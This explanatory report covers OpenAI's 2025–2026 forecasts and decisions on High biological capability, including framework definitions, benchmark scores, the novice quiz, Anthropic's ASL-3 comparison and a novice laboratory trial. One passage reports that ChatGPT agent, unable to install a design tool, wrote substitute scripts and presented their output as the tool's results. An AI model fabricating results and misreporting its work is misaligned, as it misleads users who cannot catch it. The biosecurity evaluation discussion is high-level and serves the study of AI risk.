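# OpenAI's 2025 forecast that its models would soon reach High biological capability

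## The forecast of February 2025 and what OpenAI meant by High

OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, tests its artificial intelligence models before release for a short list of severe risks, including the risk that a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. It grades the results against thresholds that it wrote itself. In February 2025 it forecast that its models would soon reach the threshold it calls High in biology, which means that a model can meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. In July it treated a new product, ChatGPT agent, as having High capability, as Semafor reported in *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025). It is much harder to determine whether anyone had shown that the agent had this capability than to confirm that OpenAI applied the label.

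OpenAI made the forecast in its *Deep Research System Card* (2025), dated 25 February. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model on its capabilities, tests and safeguards. Deep research is a ChatGPT feature that searches the web in many steps and writes up what it finds, using an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. OpenAI wrote that several biology tests indicated its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats". It expected capability to keep rising rapidly, and so expected the models to cross the High threshold "in the near future".

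OpenAI gave no date or probability, so the forecast is hard to score. The near future has no fixed end, and OpenAI itself would decide when the forecast had come true.

OpenAI rated deep research itself Medium, one level below High, because it could help experts plan the reproduction of a known threat. OpenAI had already given the same rating to o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model. It now expected its models to progress from helping experts to helping beginners.

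### The definition before and after April 2025

These ratings come from the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for testing models for severe risks and deciding which safeguards they need. The version in force in February, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), had four levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. A model would reach High in this field if it could either enable an expert to develop a novel threat or give anyone with basic training in a relevant field enough help to create a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat. OpenAI's example of basic training was an introductory undergraduate biology course.

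Seven weeks after the forecast, on 15 April, the company replaced this text. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model has High capability if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. "Counterfactual" means that OpenAI counts only help beyond what the same person could have done with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021.

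The baseline year predates ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022, so the baseline leaves out nearly everything that people have since learned to do with chatbots. In the 2023 version, OpenAI compared models with "existing resources" such as textbooks and search engines, a standard that rises as each generation of models becomes an existing resource. A fixed baseline keeps the standard from rising, and it also makes High easier to reach than a comparison with the tools of 2025 would.

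The new definition is narrower in other respects. Helping an expert develop a novel threat no longer counts as High, and it counts as Critical only if the threat is highly dangerous. OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a separate list of subjects for further research. The February forecast referred to novices and known threats, so it fits the April definition better than the one in force at the time.

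At this level, OpenAI wants to keep biological or chemical terrorism by non-state groups from becoming more frequent. The framework covers only "severe harm", which the company defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The 2023 version had the same dollar figure but used "many individuals" instead of thousands.

The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior OpenAI staff, reviews the test results and recommends a capability level and matching safeguards. OpenAI's leadership makes the decision and may do so without the group. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse the decision. For its automated tests, OpenAI sets scores in advance that would suggest a threshold is close, but the group weighs all the evidence. OpenAI put no such scores in the biology section of the February card, so an outsider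 could not tell from the results how far the model was from High.

### A new rule for release

In February 2025, OpenAI's rules allowed it to release only models rated Medium or below "post-mitigation", meaning with their safeguards in place. OpenAI (2025) restated this rule on 7 February in an update on its voluntary commitments for the Paris AI summit, and printed it beside the ratings on the web page for its *Deep research System Card* (2025). OpenAI tested one version of a model without the final safety training and another with it. If the first version rated High, OpenAI could still release the model if safeguards brought the finished version down to Medium. Restricting the model to trusted users could count as such a safeguard.

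The April framework abolished the second rating. OpenAI now measures capability on a version of the model that almost never refuses, and adding protections doesn't change the resulting level. OpenAI may release a High model if its protections "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and the Safety Advisory Group judges separately whether they do. OpenAI also reduced the levels to two, according to its post announcing the change, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025): High, for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical, for those that could open new ones. It was still using both levels in August 2026, when it wrote that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity.

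OpenAI had good reason to make the change. It called its earlier practice of re-running capability tests on the safeguarded model "flawed", and the deep research results show the problem. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the launched model scored 0% because it refused to answer. That score measures how the model responds to a plain request, so it is poor evidence of what a determined user could get out of it.

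But the new rule depends on the word "sufficiently", whereas the old one set a limit that outsiders could identify. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found it very unclear what level of assurance would be enough. OpenAI also allowed itself to adjust its requirements if another developer released a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI said so publicly, overall risk did not rise meaningfully and its own protections stayed stronger than the other developer's.

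The meaning of reaching High changed after OpenAI made its forecast. At the time of the forecast, OpenAI could not release a model that reached High until safeguards had lowered the rating. By the summer, it could launch a product and announce the same day that the model had reached High.

### The test results behind the forecast

For the question sets in the February card, OpenAI asked the model questions and, where it had a human score, compared the two. None of these sets had a novice use the model. OpenAI based its argument mainly on four of the tests, and versions of them appear in its later cards.

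| Test | What it measures | Best deep research score | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | Working out why a virology experiment failed; multiple choice, with images | 62% | About 40% (average) |
| Open-ended protocol questions | Correcting an error planted in a published laboratory protocol; written answers | 28% | 42% (median expert), 54% (expert consensus) |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Practical know-how that specialists seldom write down; multiple choice | 72% | 63% (80th-percentile expert), 80% (expert consensus) |
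| Long-form biological risk questions | Accuracy on sensitive information across five stages of creating a threat; written answers | Above 20% at every stage | None given |

The virology result looks the most alarming but may be the least informative. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, supplied 350 questions whose answers were not online. The version of deep research without safety training scored 62% with web access, and the launched version scored 55%. Every model OpenAI tested beat the human average of 40%, including GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024 that the company had not rated High. OpenAI did not publish that average until its next card, and it did not describe who the humans were in either card.

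For the protocol questions, OpenAI took 108 multiple-choice questions from FutureHouse, a research laboratory, and removed the answer options. This made the test more like real laboratory work, where a person whose experiment has failed does not get a list of possible causes to choose from. Nineteen scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience answered the same questions. Deep research scored 28%, well below the median scientist's 42%.

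By contrast, o3-mini and every later model beat the expert score of 38.4% on BioLP-Bench, a similar published set of 800 questions about 11 laboratory protocols. OpenAI regarded its own protocol test as more diverse and better verified, and it treated BioLP-Bench as contaminated, meaning that a model might have seen the material in training or online. It saw no sign that deep research had looked up the solutions. The same caution applies to deep research's score of 90% on the biology part of WMDP, a public multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. Both o1 and o3-mini had already scored 86% on that part.

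Tacit knowledge is the kind workers learn from colleagues or failed attempts, and biosecurity specialists have long considered it an obstacle for amateurs. OpenAI wrote these tacit knowledge questions with Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy that had worked with dangerous agents in national security, and never published them. Deep research scored 68% or 72%, depending on whether it could browse, which was better than a strong individual expert but worse than the consensus of experts.

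Gryphon also helped design the long-form questions. An earlier OpenAI model graded the answers, after a biosecurity expert had checked its marking. OpenAI judged the test close to saturation, the point at which a test no longer separates better models from worse ones. It also concluded that the versions without safety training seemed able to assemble information relevant to biological risk. OpenAI did not explain how the test could be near its ceiling at scores it described only as above 20%.

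Experts from Signature Science, a contractor, probed the model for ideas about novel threats and found it clearly better than o1, the previous large reasoning model. But in 31 scenarios it never reached High or Critical, and it gave no answer that the experts considered both novel and technically feasible. A second group of specialists, who reviewed the test results and had limited use of the model, thought the average novice "would not be fully enabled" by it to create a biological threat.

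Together, these results reasonably support "near". Deep research matched or beat individual experts on much of what multiple-choice questions can test, it improved on its predecessors on most of the measures, and scores on some of the tests were approaching the maximum. The case against "across" rests on the protocol questions and on the second group of experts, the only people asked about novices. Those experts' phrase leaves a good deal open, since a model may substantially help someone without fully enabling them.

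No score on these tests could also have settled whether a model was High, because High is defined by how much a model helps a novice. A beginner might gain far more from a model weaker than any expert than from the tools available in 2021, and might still fail at real laboratory work with help from a model that beats experts on paper. In 2023 OpenAI had sketched a more direct test in a sample scorecard with the numbers left blank. Students with some biology coursework would attempt a written planning task, some with only a search engine and others with a search engine and a GPT model. The February card included no test of that kind. OpenAI did warn that its results were a lower bound, because better prompting or further training might improve the model's performance.

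### The forecast repeated in April and June

OpenAI repeated the forecast almost word for word on 16 April. The system card for o3 and the smaller o4-mini (OpenAI, 2025) placed both models below High in the first assessment under the new framework. OpenAI had written in the framework a day earlier that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology.

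One result had changed, partly closing the widest gap in the February results within seven weeks. A helpful-only version of o3, a research version trained to answer without refusing, scored above the median expert's 42% on the protocol questions when it could browse the web, but below the consensus score of 54%. No o3 or o4-mini model reached the consensus score of 80% on tacit knowledge. OpenAI did not release the helpful-only version, and the Safety Advisory Group still found that the models did not reach High. OpenAI did not specify in the card what further result would have changed that finding.

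On 18 June 2025, OpenAI published a post titled *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*. It wrote that it expected "upcoming AI models" to reach High, confirmed that o3 was still below that level, and described the safeguards it was preparing. It acknowledged that its assessments relied on hard-to-test assumptions about how someone would make a weapon, and that they could not definitively predict real-world misuse. OpenAI was planning laboratory studies of how well novices do on harmless stand-in tasks, but would put safeguards in place without waiting for those studies.

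Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave the most specific version of the forecast in an interview for Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent*. He said the company expected some of o3's successors "to hit that level". Axios noted that OpenAI gave no exact timeframe for the first of them. Heidecke added that the worry was about copying threats already familiar to experts, and that models were not yet creating unknown ones.

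Some press coverage overstated OpenAI's claim. Axios described the people who might benefit as "those without a background in biology", whereas OpenAI meant novices with a basic technical background. *OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk of aiding bioweapons development* (Nolan, 2025) went further, referring to people with no scientific background. It also called High the company's highest risk tier, but Critical is higher, and OpenAI had not forecast that its models would reach Critical in biology.

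## ChatGPT agent in July 2025: the first launch treated as High

OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025, 142 days after it published the forecast. The agent is in the same model family as o3. It combines deep research with Operator, an earlier OpenAI product that controls a web browser for the user, and it can also run code and draw on a user's files. OpenAI announced in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it would "treat this launch as High capability" in biology and chemistry, as the Safety Advisory Group had recommended, and apply the safeguards for that level. It had not done this for any earlier model.

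OpenAI immediately added that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm, and that it was acting as a precaution. It repeated the caveat in the launch announcement, *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025).

The label also covers chemistry, but OpenAI prioritized biological tests because it considered biological threats potentially more severe. It used those tests to assess both fields, and none of the capability tests in the card deals only with chemical weapons.

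### The argument from small steps

OpenAI reasoned that its previous models were already very close to reaching High and that the agent was slightly better. Recent gains might look minor individually, but together they "can move the model across the High capability threshold".

This argument guards against the mistake of comparing each new model only with the last one and waiting for an obvious jump before acting. Many small gains could then carry a developer's models far past the threshold without ever triggering the safeguards. The commentary *GPT Agent is standing by* defended OpenAI on similar grounds, arguing that a developer should use safeguards when it might need them, without waiting for proof that it does. It also reproduced a post by Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, who wrote that releasing the agent without such protections would have been "deeply irresponsible",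 even though the company could not say for sure that the model would enable a novice to cause biological harm.

But the argument shows only that small gains could eventually add up to High capability, not that they had done so by July. OpenAI named no score or combination of scores that marked the threshold. The same reasoning would have applied in April to o3, which had improved on deep research, yet OpenAI reported that the Safety Advisory Group found then that o3 did not reach High. OpenAI did not explain which of the agent's results led to the different decision, or what result would have kept the agent below High.

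A company can sensibly protect against a danger it hasn't measured, so none of this makes the safeguards a bad decision. But if OpenAI deliberately applies the High label early, the label is weak evidence that the predicted capability has arrived.

Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, described the threshold in a way that widens this gap. In a thread that *GPT Agent is standing by* also reproduced, she wrote that OpenAI classifies a model as High if, before any safety controls, it could significantly lower barriers to biological misuse, "even if risk isn't certain". The April framework's definition has no such clause. On Gu's account, OpenAI would give the same label to a model it only suspects can help novices and to one it has shown to help them.

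### What the capability tests found

OpenAI reran its four main question sets from February, and the results on three of them showed no sign of a jump. On virology troubleshooting, the helpful-only agent with web access scored no higher than earlier models. On tacit knowledge, every model beat the strong individual expert but not the expert consensus, as deep research had in February. On the long-form questions, the agent and o3 with browsing both scored above 20%, as OpenAI had reported for deep research.

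The agent set a record on the open-ended protocol questions but scored below the median expert's 42%. In April, OpenAI had reported 43% for the helpful-only o3 with browsing, just above the median expert. This was the only result that had seemed to close the widest gap in the February evidence. OpenAI lowered that figure after further decontamination, meaning work to exclude answers that a model could have looked up, and every model now fell short of the median.

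Eight members of SecureBio's AI group used the helpful-only agent and judged it roughly equal to o3, except on tasks that benefit from finding and combining many sources, where it did better. They thought this improvement gave the agent some new capabilities that a malicious actor would find particularly useful.

To test this, SecureBio chose hard questions that o3 usually failed and control questions that o3 always answered correctly. On virology, the agent matched o3, passing the ten controls and failing the fifteen hard questions. On ten very difficult biology questions that depended on searching the literature, it answered four correctly, against an average of 1.5 for o3 over ten runs. The sample is small, and a model with o3's average success rate would get four or more right by luck about one time in twenty. SecureBio had also picked questions that suited a strong searcher and that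 o3 tended to get wrong, so the result is weak evidence about the agent's ability in biology generally.

Two more of SecureBio's question sets produced no useful comparison because the product's behaviour apparently changed during testing. The agent began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning instead of a long chain of searches, and its scores dropped below o3's.

The agent performed unevenly on practical computer tasks. It wrote nearly perfect code for a routine DNA design exercise, and it partly completed a simulated task about obtaining a pathogen, getting past an error that had usually stopped earlier models. On a third task, it could not install a biological design tool, so it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the tool's results. A novice would have more trouble than an expert catching such a fabrication.

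OpenAI also invited seven specialists in biosafety and biosecurity to spend three to five hours each with the helpful-only agent. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 on a scale of 1 to 10. They put it near the level of a subject expert on knowledge and troubleshooting questions, but found it less reliable on tasks where it had to act on its own. They thought it could compress days of research into minutes, chiefly for graduate students and researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience and judgement.

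The experts were more cautious about how much the agent could help beginners. They thought an undergraduate with some biology would still need practical skills and critical judgement, and that the agent still gave wrong details that could set back even a semi-experienced actor by months and cost thousands of dollars. They saw the real threat in a resourceful, persistent novice. That is a reason for concern, but it is expert opinion about novices, the same kind of evidence OpenAI had in February.

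Signature Science looked at novel weapons, which are relevant to the Critical level. Its experts found that the model could summarise published work well but gave no significant help in designing new threats beyond what existing resources provide.

The clearest gain in this evidence is in gathering scattered information. How much that helps a beginner depends on whether the main obstacle is information or laboratory skill, which none of these tests could determine.

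### The novice quiz

OpenAI ran one experiment in which people without biology training used the agent. The experiment tested the safeguards, so participants used a pre-release version with protections in place.

OpenAI first tested the method on experienced red teamers (people who probe models for harmful output) with no background in biosafety. A vendor then organised contractors with backgrounds in science or engineering fields other than biology. After at least a day of practice with the agent, each person took two 60-minute quizzes, one with the agent and one with search engines and other resources but no language model. Each quiz had 10 to 15 long-answer questions about producing either a toxin or a bacterial agent. Graders gave partial credit based on how specific and complete an answer was.

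| Quiz topic | Without the agent | With the agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxin | 44.7% ± 4.3 (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9 (48 people) | +5.8 points |
| Bacterium | 37.8% ± 7.4 (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7 (33 people) | −0.9 points |

The ± figures are 95% confidence intervals for the average scores. OpenAI measured the size of the differences with Cohen's d, which is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. If d is 0.6 and scores follow a bell curve, the average person with the agent does better than about 73% of the people without it. OpenAI designed the study to detect an effect of that size and called it large, though the usual rule of thumb treats 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

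Converting roughly from the published intervals, the agent would have had to raise the average score by about 14 points on the toxin quiz and 16 on the bacterium quiz to reach an effect size (d) of 0.6. The observed effects come to a d of about 0.26 on the toxin quiz and close to zero on the bacterium quiz.

OpenAI then tested whether the effect exceeded 0.6, where a low p-value would have supported a larger effect, and obtained p-values of 0.95 for the toxin and 0.99 for the bacterium. Testing the same data for an effect smaller than 0.6 gives p-values of about 0.05 and 0.01, which is reasonable evidence against a large effect, though only borderline for the toxin. This is more informative than simply failing to show a large effect, which a study with very few participants would nearly always do.

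The quiz results are compatible with a moderate true improvement, such as 8 points on both quizzes. The toxin results fit anything from a 3-point loss to a 15-point gain, and the bacterium results fit anything from a 13-point loss to an 11-point gain. Later in the same card, OpenAI cited the quiz as showing that novices could not gain "significant uplift", which is right only if "significant" means large.

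The safeguards make it even harder to use the quiz as evidence of whether the agent had High capability. OpenAI's framework measures capability without safeguards, but the agent may have refused to answer, or answered vaguely, when a helpful-only version would have given full instructions. A weak result may therefore mean either that safeguards held back a dangerous model or that the model had little to offer.

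The exercise also differed greatly from the threat that concerned OpenAI. The company assumed that an attacker would need to use the model persistently for weeks or months, whereas these participants had an hour. They wrote answers and did no laboratory work, which a later trial with novices covered. They also came from outside biology, so some may have lacked the "basic relevant technical background" in the framework's definition of a novice. OpenAI called the exercise an imperfect proxy that gave "some additional reassurance".

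An experiment closer to the definition would have compared novices using the helpful-only agent with novices limited to older tools. OpenAI's invited experts used a helpful-only version, but the company reported no such trial in the system card.

### Anthropic's similar decision in May

Anthropic had taken a comparable step two months earlier, when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections for models that can significantly help people with a basic technical background obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had not determined whether the model needed these protections. After launching its previous model, it had decided to apply them to the next one, partly so that it could start improving them before they became necessary.

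Anthropic's policy states the burden of proof more clearly. *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the stronger standard applies when a model reaches the threshold or when the company has not yet determined that the model is sufficiently far below it. Anthropic added that it might remove the protections if further testing showed that Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold.

Anthropic also published a trial with people in the system card for Claude Opus 4. It gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only basic internet resources scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much, though everyone still made critical errors. *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of the Future of Life Institute's comparison of seven AI developers, listed this trial for Anthropic and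 none for the other six, including OpenAI.

Anthropic had calculated that uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift was below the lower limit, but Anthropic applied ASL-3 anyway because the result was too close to rule the danger out. Like OpenAI, Anthropic relied on judgement, but it published a measurement and two limits that outsiders could compare with its decision. It kept some of its other thresholds and results secret.

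The contrast between the two trials also shows that OpenAI's quiz is limited evidence. Anthropic removed the safeguards, gave participants two days, and found a much larger difference. The tasks and models also differed, so the published figures don't show which change mattered most. Anthropic's trial doesn't show that a novice could build anything, either. In *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), the company still described its decision as precautionary and called text-based trials "imperfect proxies" for real-world scenarios.

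### How the press reported the launch

The press generally reported that OpenAI had acted, but less consistently reported that it lacked definitive evidence. The headline of Nolan (2025), *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid dangerous bioweapon development*, stated the capability as a fact, and the article explained that the High label "means the model can provide meaningful assistance" to novices. The article reported the precautionary approach and Gu's statement that OpenAI had no definitive evidence further down, so a reader who stopped early would have come away with a stronger claim than OpenAI had made.

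The newsletter Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* quoted the caveat in full and reported that the agent beat o3 on some tests and matched it on others. Semafor used cautious wording such as "might" and "could potentially" but left out the sentence about evidence. It used designing a virus as an example of the harm, although the High threshold concerns help with known threats.

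IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Classifies ChatGPT Agent as High Bio-Risk* reported that OpenAI had "officially classified" the product as a high bio-risk tool. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, was more careful in *Risky Business*. It called the classification a significant step and said it reflected OpenAI's belief that there was a risk of the agent helping novices.

OpenAI's own staff had encouraged the less cautious version. In the system card, the company wrote that it would "treat" the launch as High. But in the posts that *GPT Agent is standing by* reproduced, Barak and Gu both called the agent the first model that OpenAI had "classified" as High, and Gu referred to the period before "we reached High capability". Both included the caveat about evidence, but only after announcing the classification.

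## GPT-5, its successors and the evidence from novices in a laboratory

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, three weeks after ChatGPT agent, and applied the High label again. The label covered gpt-5-thinking, the GPT-5 model that reasons at length before answering. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) repeated OpenAI's caveat that the company lacked definitive evidence, and added that the model "remains on the cusp of being able to reach this capability".

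OpenAI had also used the words "on the cusp" in February. Five months later, after two High launches, it still described crossing the High threshold as something in the future.

OpenAI also changed its reason for the High label. It had argued that several small gains might already have added up to High capability in the agent, but it treated gpt-5-thinking as High "primarily to ensure organizational readiness" for later updates that might be more capable. The label is therefore even weaker evidence about GPT-5's capability than it was about the agent's.

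### GPT-5 was about level with o3

SecureBio, which had also tested the agent, ran GPT-5 and o3 ten times each on its own question sets. OpenAI had placed o3 below High in April.

| SecureBio test | gpt-5-thinking | o3 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 41.4% | 42.0% | 22.6% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 53.7% | 58.3% | 30.8% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 48.0% | 49.2% | 32.4% |
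| World Class Biology | 47.6% | 44.1% | None given |

The two largest gaps favour different models, and the others are within the variation between runs. Both models scored far above the human experts, who answered questions chosen to suit their specialties. xAI's Grok 4 scored in a similar range on most of the tests. SecureBio's staff also probed the helpful-only versions by hand and found GPT-5 and o3 broadly similar. On a long virology design exercise, GPT-5 scored 0.825 out of 1 and o3 scored 0.830. GPT-5 did somewhat worse than o3 on a laboratory automation task.

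Removing refusals seems to have lowered scores on one of these tests. The helpful-only GPT-5 scored 42.9% on human pathogens, about 11 points below the finished model, and o3 had a similar gap. OpenAI's framework relies on models that almost never refuse. Testing them avoids underestimating capability because of refusals, but may still underestimate it if removing refusals also weakens the model.

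OpenAI's own tests gave similar results. The agent still scored highest on the open-ended protocol questions, though below the median expert's 42%, and o3 still scored highest on tacit knowledge. GPT-5 led only on TroubleshootingBench, a new test, where it beat o3 by one percentage point.

TroubleshootingBench is a useful addition because the answers to its questions are harder to look up. Scientists with doctorates wrote down 52 protocols they had used, altered any that came from publications, and wrote three questions about errors in each. Twelve other experts then took the test. OpenAI used the 80th-percentile expert score, 36.4%, as an "indicative threshold" for models, which was the closest these biology assessments had come to a published pass mark.

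### The open-weight models OpenAI kept below High

In the same week, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models that anyone can download, alter and run without OpenAI's involvement. To test what an attacker could turn them into, OpenAI trained a version of the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the Safety Advisory Group concluded that even this version did not reach High.

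That conclusion again rested on a comparison with o3. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) found that the altered model scored one point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge but lower on OpenAI's other biology tests. On SecureBio's tests, it performed about as well as o3 on average. They concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capability that other open models already offered.

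Within a few days, OpenAI treated GPT-5, which was roughly level with o3, as High and judged another model below High partly because it did not exceed o3. These decisions are compatible if OpenAI applied the GPT-5 label to prepare for later updates, as it wrote, but hard to reconcile if the label was based on measured capability.

Precaution alone doesn't explain the difference, because the argument for it is stronger with an open-weight model. OpenAI can add safeguards to GPT-5 after launch, but it cannot recall a downloaded model. A High rating was also easier to accommodate for GPT-5, because OpenAI had already built High safeguards for the agent and could extend them, whereas the same rating would have made gpt-oss very difficult to release at all. Nothing in either document shows that this influenced the decision, but the possibility is a reason to want a threshold that outsiders can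 check.

### How the wording changed in 2026

By March 2026 OpenAI had stopped attaching the caveat about evidence to its biology rating. In the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the company wrote that it was "continuing to treat" the model as High, as it had treated GPT-5.2, and did not say whether it now had definitive evidence. In the cybersecurity section, however, it said it was treating the model as High although it "cannot be certain" that the model had the relevant capabilities.

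The biology results for GPT-5.4 don't explain the change. All the models OpenAI compared still scored below the experts' consensus on the protocol questions, and GPT-5.4 did only slightly better than its predecessors on TroubleshootingBench. The one new result was that GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 passed the consensus score of 80% on tacit knowledge, but only if OpenAI counted every refusal or partial answer as correct.

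That allowance also points to a weakness in the test. OpenAI had listed training to remove refusals among its methods for drawing out a model's full ability when it tested GPT-5, but for GPT-5.4 it named only prompting and scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools or work in steps). If refusals are lowering the score, the true result lies between the two figures, and testing a helpful-only model would have been the obvious way to narrow the range.

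On 3 June 2026, OpenAI published the *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* for a version of GPT-5.5 with extra training for life sciences research, available only to approved organisations. OpenAI wrote in the introduction that the biology evaluations "met our threshold for High capability" and fell below Critical. This claim about the results was much firmer than anything it had written about the agent or GPT-5. Later in the document, however, OpenAI went back to "treating this launch as High", as it had done for GPT-5.5.

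The table sets the scores beside the expert scores that OpenAI had published with its earlier models.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended protocol questions | 37.3% | 36.4% | 36.7% | 42% (median), 54% (consensus) |
| TroubleshootingBench | 44.1% | 53.3% | 49.6% | 36.4% (80th percentile) |
| Tacit knowledge | 78.3% | 81.1% | 81.7% | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (consensus) |
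| Virology troubleshooting, several answers may be right | 53.7% | 51.2% | 55.3% | 22.1% (median) |

These results are stronger than those of 2025. All three models passed the indicative threshold on TroubleshootingBench, and two slightly exceeded the expert consensus on tacit knowledge, although for the tacit knowledge test OpenAI used the most common of 32 answers to each question. The models still scored below the median scientist on the protocol questions, the test on which deep research had fallen furthest behind in February 2025.

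OpenAI did not identify which of these scores met the High threshold. GPT-5.5 beat GPT-Rosalind-5.5 on two of the four tests, so it isn't clear whether the ordinary model also met the threshold. OpenAI did publish pass marks for two other tests, which measure how well a model judges protein designs and writes DNA sequences. The pass marks were 50% and 80%, and the best scores were 3.1% and 16.5%. Those abilities matter more for designing something new than for helping a beginner copy something known, so the low scores support the finding that the model was below Critical but do little to establish that it was High.

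OpenAI also extended the High label to faster and cheaper models. *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), published in May, describes the first of OpenAI's quick-response Instant models to be treated as High in biology. In July, *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) announced that OpenAI was again "treating" models as High, this time all three in a new family, including the cheapest. Smaller models may well have caught up with the flagships of 2025, but OpenAI may also now apply the label by default, and the label alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

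The Critical level has become a current concern in cybersecurity but not, on the published record, in biology. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, OpenAI wrote that Astra was its first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. None of the seven safety points at the start of the document concerns the level of Astra's biological capability. OpenAI wrote that Astra "meets our Critical threshold" and described what the model could do to meet it, but it has not given a comparable account of what any model does for a novice in biology.

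### A trial with novices in a laboratory

The most direct public evidence on that question comes from outside OpenAI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported a randomized trial in which 153 novices tried to learn practical biology without a teacher. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. None had spent more than two weeks on the relevant kinds of laboratory work.

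The trial ran for eight weeks from 26 June 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. It randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could choose among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. GPT-5 was added when it was released, about two weeks before the trial ended. ChatGPT agent was not available. The models ran without safety classifiers, the separate programs that developers use to detect and block dangerous exchanges.

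Participants received goals but no instructions. After a pipetting exercise, they had to keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure an amount of RNA. The researchers designed the tasks to imitate the main steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants chose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and they could try as often as they liked. Staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

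The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed them, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

### What nine successes can rule out

That result can rule out some hopes and fears, but fewer than the word "null" suggests. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The experts and experienced forecasters they surveyed expected 12% and 27%. The AI group had four successes in 77 runs, which gives a standard 95% interval of about 2% to 13%. This is strong evidence against both predictions for that group.

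The relative effect is much less certain. The completion rate in the AI group was 0.79 times the rate in the internet-only group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate with the internet alone is 6.6%, the data are compatible with AI lowering it to about 1.6% or raising it to about 17%. The experts had predicted a ratio of 2.25, which is inside the interval, so they may have been right that AI would more than double the rate, even though they were wrong about how many people would finish.

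Hong and colleagues calculated that, at the low completion rate they observed, their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead.

The researchers also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Under the model's assumptions, there is an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all and only a small probability that it more than triples the chance of success. This estimate is better than the main comparison because it draws on many more successes, but it is a weaker test because the researchers chose this analysis after the trial had ended.

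Other results also suggest a modest benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% of participants with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% without it, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. It was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions, though the researchers did not correct for testing several tasks. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the steps are not independent: participants had to pass the earlier ones to reach the later ones.

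The participants' behaviour helps explain why the models' high test scores didn't carry over to the laboratory. On DNA assembly, the models often recommended wrong sequences and materials. A beginner may spend a week acting on a bad answer that a virologist could spot on a troubleshooting test. People with AI ordered materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to order the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, and people who used AI grew less convinced of its value during the trial.

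### How closely the trial fits OpenAI's definition

The trial's comparison group was close to the baseline in OpenAI's framework, which is what a novice could do with the tools available in 2021. These participants could use search engines, scientific databases, online textbooks and videos, but the researchers blocked AI chatbots and AI summaries in search results.

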